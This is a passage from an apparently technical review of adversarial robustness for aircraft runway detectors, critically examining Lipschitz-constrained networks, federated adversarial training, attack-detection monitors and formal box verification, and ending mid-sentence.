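Every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. An upper bound is easy, because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants:

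Lip(*f*ₙ ∘ … ∘ *f*₁) ≤ Lip(*f*ₙ) × … × Lip(*f*₁)

If each of fifteen layers has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound on the whole network's constant is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the bound is 1 no matter how many layers there are. LipSSD therefore replaces nearly all of SSD's layers with ones whose constant is at most 1.

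A convolution is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of that matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. Spectral normalisation, which divides all the weights by this value, is the method that takes the least computation to bring the constant down to 1. *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea* (2020) used it in a ship detector and found better performance under moderate noise, but tested the detector on noisy images rather than attacks.

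*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) identifies a drawback of spectral normalisation. The method limits only the largest singular value of each layer. The others can be much smaller, so most signals shrink as they pass through the layer, and gradients shrink on their way back. Over many layers, the network becomes far less responsive than its bound allows and loses some of its ability to represent useful functions.

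Anil and colleagues therefore make each weight matrix orthogonal, so that all its singular values equal 1. They use an iterative method due to Björck, which in its simplest form is

*A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ(I + ½(I − *A*ₖᵀ*A*ₖ))

Each step changes a singular value *s* into *s*(3 − *s*²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps per pass were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to make the constraint tight.

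Constraining a convolution takes an extra step because neighbouring patches of the image overlap. LipSSD uses reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO). *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) describes this method. RKO arranges the weights of a convolution as a matrix with one row per output channel, makes that matrix orthogonal, and then scales it down. For a 3×3 filter, each input value can appear in nine patches, so the patches together can have an ℓ2 norm up to √9 = 3 times that of the input. Dividing the weights by 3 therefore guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The actual constant may be lower because the factor of 3 is a worst case, so RKO does not guarantee that gradients keep their size.

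One SSD layer has a dilated filter, which samples input positions with gaps between them. For this layer, LipSSD uses the construction from *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), which supports dilation.

**GroupSort.** Between linear layers, most networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards information. For example, it turns the pair (2, −3), with a norm of 3.6, into (2, 0), with a norm of 2. Anil and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with constrained weights can keep its gradient at full size almost everywhere only if it is linear, and a linear network cannot represent even the absolute value function. GroupSort instead sorts small groups of values, so (2, −3) becomes (−3, 2). This only reorders the values, so neither the signal nor the gradient shrinks.

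ℓ2 pooling reduces the resolution of the features by replacing each block of values with the square root of the sum of their squares. If the blocks don't overlap, this preserves the ℓ2 norm of the features, and also the norm of the gradients during backpropagation.

Lébé and colleagues left the last layer of the box-regression branch without a Lipschitz constraint because a small Lipschitz constant can limit which boxes a detector predicts, although it doesn't limit which decisions a classifier can make. Béthune and colleagues explain this difference between regression and classification. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which score is highest, so the decision stays the same, but dividing a box coordinate by 1,000 gives a different box.

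A 1-Lipschitz output may be unable to follow a faint runway. Suppose a runway is 60 pixels wide and 20 high and differs from the grass around it by 10 grey levels. Moving it up by 5 pixels changes 1,800 colour values by 10/255 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. SSD code usually measures vertical shifts in tenths of the anchor's height, so with an anchor the same size as the runway, the correct output changes by 2.5. A 1-Lipschitz output could change by at most about 1.7.

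**Temperature.** The training loss contains a number, the temperature τ, that controls how strongly the detector favours robustness over accuracy. With two classes, written as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the loss is

L_τ = −log σ(τ · *y* · *f*(*x*))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. If a correct score has a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 at τ = 1, and doubling the margin lowers it to 0.13. Training therefore continues to widen the margin. At τ = 10, the loss is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 1, so there is almost nothing left to gain, and training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong.

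The setting τ matters less in an ordinary network, which can produce larger scores by growing its weights. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can't, so raising τ has the same effect as allowing a larger constant. Wide margins protect the network. Li and colleagues show that in a 1-Lipschitz network with several class scores, no perturbation of size ε can change the decision if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε. For this guarantee to hold at ε = 1.0, the runway score would have to exceed the background score by about 1.41.

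Training with a low temperature τ can make a network ignore small groups of examples. In a toy example by Béthune and colleagues, a network trained this way treated a small cluster containing 10% of one class as noise. The same might happen to runway images that are rare or hard to separate from the background.

Lébé and colleagues measured the trade-off on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They trained a second rebuilt detector, SLipSSD, at several temperatures. SLipSSD has the same kinds of layer as LipSSD plus a scaling factor, and in practice it behaves like a looser version of LipSSD, more accurate on clean images but less robust. Lower temperatures reduced its score on clean images and raised its score under the vanishing attack at a budget of 3.0.

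The same happened under the position attack, although the temperature appears only in the classification loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the features the backbone learns, which both outputs use. They cite *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), which found that detectors needed backbones pre-trained on attacked images to become more robust. The temperature experiments did not include runways, so nobody knows how much more robust a lower τ would make runway detectors.

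Training takes about twice as long with these constraints. Running the trained detector takes no extra computation, because the final weights can go into ordinary convolutional layers.

### What the constraints changed on runways

LipFCOS, the rebuilt FCOS, follows the same design. Its last layers for box regression and for centerness, the score that lowers the confidence of off-centre predictions, are unconstrained. The results below show mAP@50 on LARD v2, in percent, at an attack budget of 1.0.

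| Detector | Clean | Classification loss | Box position | Fabrication | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

The constraints barely changed SSD's score on clean runway images. LipSSD scored 0.3 points below the standard detector and SLipSSD 0.3 points above it. On Pascal VOC, the constraints lowered the clean score considerably, from 78.7% for SSD to 65.1% for SLipSSD and 56.6% for LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on that dataset. It has 20 classes of very different objects, while a runway detector has to separate one fairly uniform kind of object from everything else.

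Still, LipSSD is not a robust runway detector. Its score falls from 94.8% on clean images to 20.3% under the position attack. The same design keeps 70.4% at the same attack budget on KITTI, a set of driving images.

LipFCOS is far more robust to the attacks than LipSSD, but it loses 7.7 points on clean images. That is a serious drawback for a landing system, since nearly every image it processes will be free of attacks. It is unclear how much of the gain in robustness comes from the architecture. LipFCOS may simply be at a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and a LipSSD trained at a lower temperature might also lose several points on clean images and become more robust. Attacking both detectors after tuning them to the same clean score would separate the two explanations.

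LipFCOS's score under fabrication, 87.7%, is almost the same as its clean score. The attack may still have created false runways, because false boxes lower mAP only when they rank above correct ones. With a sample of 1,000 images, scores in the middle of the range also have an uncertainty of very roughly three points. This is small compared with the gaps between standard and constrained detectors, but large enough to make the five-point differences between LipSSD and SLipSSD uncertain.

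Lébé and colleagues also found that when the fabrication attack created false detections on the standard SSD, the perturbations mostly had no visible structure. The perturbations that succeeded against LipSSD were more organised and often had runway-like shapes.

This fits the theory of Béthune and colleagues, who describe an ideal 1-Lipschitz classifier whose output equals the distance from the image to the nearest image of the other class. The classifier's gradient points straight at that image, so the most efficient attack has to add real features of the other class. LipSSD is not this ideal classifier, and the evidence is a handful of pictures. But it is encouraging, since the main worry about standard detectors is that they depend on patterns unrelated to runways.

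### Whether stronger attacks would undo the gain

All four attacks use gradients, so a defence can look strong merely because its gradients are useless to an attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

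Athalye and colleagues describe three ways gradients become useless. A defence may contain steps that have no proper gradient, use randomness, or chain so many computations that gradients vanish or explode. LipSSD has no random steps, and its new layers have ordinary gradients almost everywhere. Vanishing gradients are a more serious concern, because a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can shrink a gradient but never enlarge it. If each of fifteen layers kept 70% of the gradient, less than 0.5% would reach the image.

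Orthogonal layers and GroupSort are designed to keep gradients from shrinking. This works in networks where every layer preserves gradients, but not all of LipSSD's convolutions do. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers with RKO and found that many singular values of a typical layer fell to almost zero.

Two other arguments are stronger. First, PGD with an ℓ2 budget divides the gradient by its length, so a small gradient with the right direction works as well as a large one. Second, a gradient is misleading mainly when the loss is flat around the image and changes abruptly a little further away. A 1-Lipschitz score can't change that abruptly, because it can change by at most 1.0 within a budget of 1.0. This bound applies to LipSSD's classification scores, but not to its box coordinates.

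Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of useless gradients. One is that a larger attack budget does no more damage, but in the published runway curves it does more. The runway results do not address the other four: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random search that succeeds where gradients fail, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget. The four runway attacks are all iterative and white-box, and the curves stop at a budget of 1.0. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that even a defense with none of the five signs could still have useless gradients.

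*Fluently Lying* (2026) reports a fuller check of a detector, which compared white-box attacks with attacks transferred from other networks and increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 100. The transferred attacks did almost nothing while the white-box attacks did great damage, which is the opposite of what useless gradients would produce.

Li and colleagues' classifiers of small photographs use convolutions that do preserve gradients. The larger network classified 72.2% of clean images correctly and 64.1% under PGD. Li and colleagues also proved that at least 58.3% would remain correct under any perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 36/255, so the network's accuracy under the worst such perturbation is between 58.3% and 64.1%. LipSSD has no proven lower bound, so its score under the worst perturbation could be anywhere from 0 to 20.3%.

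Errors in the code for attacks or Lipschitz constraints are another risk. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) warns that unverified attack implementations and uneven computing budgets can bias robustness tests. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2026) reports that tests for its library of Lipschitz layers uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

Stronger attacks would probably narrow the gap between the standard and constrained detectors, almost entirely by lowering the constrained detectors' results, since SSD's 1.6% can hardly fall further. But the gap seems unlikely to disappear, because the limit on the classification scores is a mathematical property of the layers and does not depend on the attack.

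### Whether the free box layer is the weak point

The position attack did the most damage to every detector in the table. Lébé and colleagues relaxed the Lipschitz constraint at the box output, and the two may be connected.

In principle, the free last layer could let a perturbation shift a box much further. If the box output were 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size 1.0 could shift a box vertically by at most a tenth of the anchor's height, in SSD's usual units. For a runway 20 pixels high, this is 2 pixels, which would lower the IoU of a perfect box to 0.82, and the box would still count as correct. With a free last layer whose largest singular value is 20, the same perturbation could shift the box by up to 40 pixels.

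LipFCOS fits this explanation best, keeping 67.1% under the classification attack and 37.4% under the position attack. LipSSD fits it poorly. Its classification output is constrained and its box output is not, yet it kept 22.4% under the classification attack and 20.3% under the position attack. On Pascal VOC the order is reversed, with LipSSD keeping 33.2% under the position attack and 16.6% under the classification attack at a budget of 3.0. If the unconstrained box output were the main cause, the position attack should do the most damage there too.

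The standard detectors, which have no Lipschitz constraints, are also weakest against the position attack on runways, so the runways themselves may be part of the explanation. They are small and often very flat in the image, and a shift of a few pixels is enough to bring the IoU below 0.5. The unconstrained box layer probably makes this worse, at least in LipFCOS, but the published scores can't separate the two causes. Training the same detector with a constrained box layer would directly test the layer's effect.

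The free layer also makes it harder to guarantee robustness. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a fully constrained segmentation network and used its Lipschitz constant to compute a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within a given budget. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a 1024×1024 image. A similar one could limit how far LipSSD's class scores move, but a guarantee about the boxes would also have to include the free layer's constant, and might be too loose to use.

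### Adding adversarial training

A developer can combine Lipschitz constraints with adversarial training, since the first changes the network and the second changes the images it learns from. Lébé and colleagues tried the combination on Pascal VOC using Zhang and Wang's method, which trains a detector on images attacked through the classification loss and the position loss. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 in training and 5.0 in testing.

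| Detector on Pascal VOC | Clean | Classification loss | Box position | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

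At this attack budget, adversarial training improved robustness much more than the Lipschitz constraints did. It lowered SSD's clean score by about as many points as the SLipSSD design did, but the scores under attack were several times higher.

Combining Lipschitz constraints with adversarial training made the detector slightly worse against the attacks used in training and better against the other four. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other and highlight a gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks. That gain was under mislabelling, and the next largest, 5.2 points, was under DAG, but neither attack applies to runways. On the four attacks that do apply, the combined detector gained 3.6 points under fabrication and 1.6 under vanishing, and lost 3.6 and 1.4 under the other two, which were used in training. Both adversarially trained detectors average about 29%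 over these four attacks, but the combined one scores 2.9 points lower on clean images.

Lébé and colleagues did not test the combination on runways. The results there could be quite different, because the constraints lowered SSD's clean score by at least 13.6 points on Pascal VOC but hardly at all on LARD v2.

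## Adversarial training of a runway model shared between five clients

In adversarial training, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average loss on images attacked within a set budget. Lébé and colleagues tried this only on everyday photographs. The developer has to recompute the attacks as the weights change, so with a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

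Only one published study appears to have tried adversarial training of a shared runway model. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), Li, Angelov and colleagues trained a model on LARD v1 at Lancaster University, two years before the tests on SSD and FCOS. (This is not the Li who studied orthogonal convolutions.) Nobody seems to have repeated or extended the experiment, although three of the Lancaster researchers later wrote a general survey of defences.

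### How the clients train one model

Federated learning lets several organisations train a network together without pooling their data. Each organisation, or client, receives the current model, trains it on its own images and sends back only the updated weights. A server then averages them:

φ = Σ (|D*ₘ*| / |D|) · φ*ₘ*

Here φ*ₘ* stands for the weights from client *m*, |D*ₘ*| for the number of images that client has, and |D| for the total. The server returns the average to the clients and the next round begins. This method could suit landing systems, since companies such as Daedalean have real approach footage that they do not publish.

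Li and colleagues simulated the five Lancaster clients by dividing the 14,433 training images of LARD v1 at random, giving each client 2,800 and keeping the remaining 433 for validation. Every client therefore had roughly 88 views of each of the 32 training runways. This design doesn't test the harder case in which clients have different data, for example if each airline contributed only images of the airports it serves. A random split also puts near-copies of training images into the validation set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) splits the same dataset by runway to avoid this. The Lancaster test images come from other airports, so this overlap doesn't affect the final scores.

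The shared model is a ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer with 307 million weights. It cuts the image into squares of 16×16 pixels and relates every square to every other one. Li and colleagues pre-trained it on 35,000 road images with labelled lanes, because painted lanes and runways have similar features. They then froze its weights during training on runways.

What the clients do train is a set of small scale-and-shift layers, plus the output layer. After each operation in the frozen network, such a layer multiplies every feature by one number and adds another:

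*z*′ = γ ⊙ *z* + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Each client trains about 1.5 million numbers, half a percent of the model, and sends only those to the server. The extra layers also cost nothing once training is over. If the operation before them is *Wz* + *b*, then

γ ⊙ (*Wz* + *b*) + β = (γ ⊙ *W*)*z* + (γ ⊙ *b* + β)

where γ multiplies the rows of *W*. This is a linear layer of the original size, so the developer can merge γ and β into the old weights.

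**Separate normalisation.** Each client attacks its own images and trains on pairs of clean and attacked images. Normalisation layers rescale features using their mean and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images, so the averages of a layer that handles both may fit neither. Li and colleagues therefore use batch normalisation for clean images. For attacked images, they use random normalisation aggregation, which picks at random among several kinds of normalisation. Of the 25 combinations they tried, this one had the lowest error under attack, 23.4%. Using batch normalisation for both gave 27.5%, and the worst combination gave 41.2%.

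Lébé and colleagues also found signs that batch normalisation and adversarial training work poorly together. On Pascal VOC, their adversarially trained SSD reached a clean mAP@50 of 46.6% with batch normalisation and 64.1% without it, and the version without it also did better under all six attacks. The two versions seem to have been trained with different optimisers, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

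In flight, nobody knows whether an image is clean or attacked, so a system with two kinds of normalisation needs a rule for choosing between them. Li and colleagues do not give one. If attacked test images went through the normalisation layers for attacked images, the model had information that it would not have in service.

The loss they print for each client is also incomplete:

L*ₘ* = (1/N) Σ ‖(γ_clean ⊙ *x* + β_clean) − (γ_adv ⊙ *a* + β_adv)‖²

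The loss has a sensible aim, to pull the features of an attacked image *a* towards those of its clean counterpart *x*. But its formula does not include the correct answer for the image, and setting every γ and β to zero would reduce the loss to zero. Training must also have used a loss on the predictions, which Li and colleagues do not specify.

### Which component lowered the error

Li and colleagues used seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool look for the smallest change that makes a classifier fail. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes only the most influential pixels, and SSAH changes fine detail. Applying every attack to the 2,221 synthetic and 103 real test images gives 15,547 and 721 attacked images, respectively.

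The table shows the average error under attack, in percent, with each component switched on or off. Lower is better.

| Adversarial learning | Federated learning | Scale-and-shift layers | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| no | no | yes | 52.3 | 59.0 |
| no | yes | no | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| yes | no | no | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| yes | no | yes | 34.8 | 42.6 |
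| yes | yes | no | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 21.4 | 29.0 |

Adversarial learning had the largest effect, lowering the error on synthetic images by 17.5 to 22.7 points, depending on the other components. The scale-and-shift layers are meant to reduce communication, and in the federated model they did so without raising the error.

The benefit of federated learning, between 8.3 and 13.4 points, is surprisingly large. Averaging models trained on parts of a dataset is usually meant to match one model trained on all of it, and rarely beats it by this much. The models without federated learning were probably trained on only one client's 2,800 images, which would mean the federated ones had five times as much data. Li and colleagues do not say how many images the non-federated models used, but they attribute the benefit to features learned from different clients' data. They also found that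 the error fell as they added clients and levelled off between five and seven, which fits this explanation. There is little reason to think that sharing a model protects it from pixel attacks.

Sharing the model can create a new risk, because a client with tampered training images can corrupt it for everyone. Li and colleagues mention such poisoning as a motivation, but they did not simulate a malicious client; they trained on attacked images as part of the defence.

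Without attacks, the full model's error was 19.5% on synthetic images and 26.3% on real ones, so the attacks added only 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points. LipFCOS, the most robust detector in the tests by Lébé and colleagues, lost more than half of its clean score to the position attack. This doesn't show that the Lancaster model is more robust, because its error and LipFCOS's score are different kinds of quantity and the strength of the attacks on it is unknown.

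### What the error measures

Li and colleagues describe their task as runway detection, but they report the average error in six quantities instead of the error in bounding boxes. The six are the distance to the runway along the approach, the vertical and lateral angles of the aircraft's path, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. In the usual design, a later stage produces these quantities, and Bougacha and colleagues leave that stage out of their study of detection.

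The Lancaster results therefore do not show how often an attack makes the model miss a runway or report a false one. Li and colleagues include a few FGSM-attacked images on which the adversarially trained model draws better boxes, but they give no IoU or mAP.

It is also unclear what the errors are percentages of. The distance is a length and the other five quantities are angles, so averaging them requires some common scale. One possibility is to divide each error by the range of values that occur on a normal approach. Dario and colleagues list such ranges for LARD:

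| Quantity | Range | 21.4% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 0.62 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | 0.34° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1.7° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 4.3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | 1.7° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 4.3° |

On this reading, the model would be useless for landing even on clean images. A lateral error of 1.7° at one nautical mile is about 55 metres, more than the width of most runways, and the clean error of 19.5% corresponds to about 50 metres. If the true values were spread evenly over each range, a program that always answered with the middle of the range would have an average error of 25%. Its largest possible error would be 50%, which is less than the undefended model's 52.5%.

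The other obvious choice, dividing each error by the true value, could let a few cases dominate the average because the lateral angle, yaw and roll are often close to zero. An estimate of 0.2° when the true value is 0.1° would count as an error of 100%.

Under either definition, the average doesn't show which quantities improved. An error in the vertical path angle can put the aircraft short of the runway, while the same relative error in roll matters much less to a system that also has inertial sensors. Adversarial training might have halved the average mainly by reducing errors in the less important angles.

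Li and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the six true values for the real images. A person labelling a video frame by hand can mark the runway's corners but cannot read off the aircraft's yaw, so the values would have to come from flight data or from a calculation with known camera settings.

### How strong the attacks were

Li and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget, norm, step size or number of steps for any attack. They also omit the network's input image size, which is needed to convert between norms. Their description would fit an FGSM attack that changes each pixel by a tenth of a grey level as well as one that changes it by 25 grey levels. The trained model's robustness would be almost meaningless against the first attack but impressive against the second.

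FGSM and PGD perturb the image up to a fixed limit, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that works, so an average over all seven attacks combines perturbations of very different sizes. DeepFool and the saliency map attack were also made for classifiers. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between two classes, and a model that outputs a distance and five angles has no such boundary. Li and colleagues do not describe how they adapted DeepFool.

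The undefended model's clean error is missing, so it is unclear how much the attacks contributed to its 52.5% error under attack. If the clean error was 20%, the attacks added 32.5 points, and adversarial learning removed much of that damage. If it was 45%, the attacks added only 7.5 points, and most of the improvement came from better training in general, perhaps because the attacked copies doubled the number of training images. The first case is more plausible because eight other runway and federated models that Li and colleagues trained had clean errors between 22.8% and 29.5% on synthetic images. However, those models have different architectures, and some came from quite different tasks, such as finding runways in radar images.

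Without that clean score, it is also impossible to tell how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On Pascal VOC, adversarial training lowered SSD's clean mAP@50 by 14.6 points. Nobody has measured the corresponding loss for a runway detector.

Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. A network can learn to handle the patterns an algorithm produces and remain vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers that had learned to resist FGSM still failed under PGD. It also isn't certain that one Lancaster model was tested against all seven attacks. If Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each attack, the 21.4% is an average over seven specialized models, and an attacker could choose an attack that the installed model was not trained on.

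Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the same Lancaster group (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), rates adversarial training as low in adaptability because it generalises poorly to unseen attacks. Lébé and colleagues share the concern, but their adversarially trained SSD was about as robust to the four attacks it had not seen in training as to the two it had. All six attacks are gradient-based, so this is evidence of transfer only between related attacks. Some of the Lancaster model's robustness would probably carry over in the same way.

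The random normalisation is another reason for caution. Athalye and colleagues identified randomness as one of three causes of useless gradients, because each gradient is computed on a slightly different network from the one that processes the image next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random choices, but Li and colleagues do not mention doing so. They also do not say whether the attacks used the defended model's gradients at all. If they computed the attacked images once, on an undefended model, the test was much easier to pass.

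The missing budget is the most damaging of these gaps, because no later study can reproduce the test or compare a result with it. The experiment still gives reasonable evidence that training on attacked runway images helps against the same attacks, since the improvement is large and appears in all four pairs of models, but it does not establish how robust the resulting model is.

### Backbones under attack

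Li and colleagues also trained the system with eleven different backbones and measured the error under the seven attacks.

| Backbone | Weights, in millions | Synthetic error (%) | Real error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138.3 | 31.4 | 42.9 |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| ResNet101 | 42.8 | 28.1 | 35.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126.8 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
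| EfficientNet-B3 | 12.0 | 25.8 | 39.1 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 38.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.0 | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.5 | 23.0 | 33.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307.1 | 21.4 | 29.0 |

The largest transformer did best and VGG16 did worst. Within each family, the larger model always had the lower error. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since VGG16 has over eleven times as many weights as EfficientNet-B3 but did worse on both image sets.

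The winning transformer, ViT-L/16, is more than twice as large as any convolutional network in the comparison, so the table doesn't show that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. At similar sizes the advantage mostly disappears. ViT-S/16 beat ResNet50 by 1.9 points on synthetic images and 1.0 on real ones, but lost to the smaller EfficientNet-B3 on synthetic images. The training method also differed, because only the transformers used scale-and-shift layers.

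Clean-image errors are also missing for the other backbones. A model that estimates position badly on clean images will have a high error under attack even if the attack has no effect. VGG16's 31.4% error could mean that it is vulnerable to the attack or only that it is inaccurate to begin with. The Lancaster table is therefore no evidence that a different backbone would have made the SSD and FCOS detectors, which both have VGG backbones, more robust.

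Small differences in the table are probably noise. The chosen pair of normalisation methods had an error of 23.4% on synthetic and real images together, but the final model uses the same pair and has an error of 21.7% when the two image sets are weighted by size. Li and colleagues do not explain this 1.7-point gap or report any repeated training runs. Other details are also inconsistent. For example, they planned to lower the learning rate after 500 and 1,000 epochs of pre-training, but pre-training lasted only 300.

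### Filtering and flagging attacked images

Another kind of defence leaves the detector unchanged and filters the image first to try to remove the perturbation, for example by blurring the image or compressing it as a JPEG. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and perturbations often consist largely of fine detail. Filters are fast and need no retraining, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that attackers who know about a filter can often bypass it by computing a perturbation that survives the filtering. A runway six pixels wide is also fine detail, so a filter strong enough to remove the perturbation may remove the runway too.

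A monitor, by contrast, tries to recognise attacked images and reject them. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust tested this approach at the German Aerospace Center on a network that marks ship pixels in satellite images. They did not test it on runways or on any view from an approaching aircraft.

Bouhlal and Brust's monitor measures several properties of each image, including its frequency content, its local texture and how much it changes when compressed as a JPEG. A classifier then decides whether the image has been attacked. For each attack, they used 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images, training the classifier on 70% of them and testing it on the rest. For FGSM, it detected 2,994 of 3,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean ones. For PGD, it detected all 3,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 7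 of 3,000 clean ones. They also tried to recognise attacks from the computer's temperature, power use and processor load, but this worked no better than guessing.

These are excellent scores on an easy version of the problem. Bouhlal and Brust trained a separate classifier for each attack and tested it only on that attack. The attacks were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the FGSM budget was about 5 grey levels and the PGD budget about 25, while the attacks on SSD and FCOS had an average budget of 0.14 grey levels per value. The attacker also tried to fool only the network, not the monitor.

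Even this low false-alarm rate would be a problem in flight. At Daedalean's six images per second, 14 false alarms in 3,000 images would mean one about every 36 seconds. Real attacks would be so rare that almost every alarm would be false. However, a system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on runway images, using a small YOLOv5 trained on LARD v1, but with blur, fog, brightness changes and noise instead of attacks. One of their monitors compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. At the lowest level of random noise, it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% on which the detector was still right. A perturbation of a fraction of a grey level would hardly change these four properties, so the monitor would probably accept the image.

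Dario and colleagues expect a different monitor, which compares values inside the detector with those recorded during correct detections, to catch adversarial attacks. On ordinary test images, the detector failed 20.2% of the time, and this monitor caught about 20% of the failures and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. With the strongest random noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of the failures.

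## Proving the worst-case box for a small runway network

Nearly all the robustness scores so far come from attacks, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better one might succeed. Trying more perturbations doesn't settle the question, because a 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, and moving each up or down by ε already gives 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ images. In *Introducing DECOMON*, a talk on Airbus's verification software, Ducoffe (2025) treats white-box attacks as a search for counterexamples, which is easier than proving that there are none.

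Formal verification computes a range that provably contains every output the network can produce for any perturbation within the budget. If the worst output in that range is acceptable, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If it is unacceptable, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range is usually wider than the real one.

Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA developed VerifIoU to do this for runway boxes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues presented the method in a 2024 preprint, *Verification for Object Detection*, and a conference paper under the name VerifIoU followed in 2025.

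### The requirement and the network

Cohen and colleagues call their requirement stability. Let *x* be an image with one runway, Ω(*x*) the set of all allowed changed versions of it, and *b*(*s*) the highest-scoring box the network returns for a version *s*. The network is stable on *x* if

min IoU(*b*(*s*), *b*_true) ≥ *t*, over all *s* in Ω(*x*)

The experiments use an IoU threshold of *t* = 0.5, as in mAP@50. Certified box accuracy is the share of test images for which the method proves that the worst-case box meets this threshold. The proof assumes that the true box stays fixed, which is reasonable for noise and changes in lighting. It would no longer apply if the camera rotated or the image shifted, because the true box would move.

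In a detector like SSD, a perturbation can also change which candidate has the highest score, so a proof has to cover every candidate that could score highest. Cohen and colleagues' network avoids this because it outputs only one box, given as the coordinates of two opposite corners. It has three convolutional layers, each halving the width and height of the features, followed by three fully connected layers. The layer sizes in the preprint imply almost 17 million weights, nearly all of them in the first fully connected layer. The network is small in that it is a short chain of simple operations, which makes it easier to verify.

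### Step one: how far each edge can move

The first step computes a lowest and highest possible value for each of the four coordinates. Cohen and colleagues compare three ways of doing this, all available in the Auto-LiRPA tool.

**Interval bound propagation (IBP)** replaces every number in the network with an interval. For noise with an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value starts as an interval with its original value as the centre *c* and ε as the radius *r*. A linear layer with weights *W* and bias *d* turns these into

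*c*′ = *Wc* + *d* and *r*′ = |*W*|*r*

where |*W*| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then applies to the two ends of the interval separately, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes:
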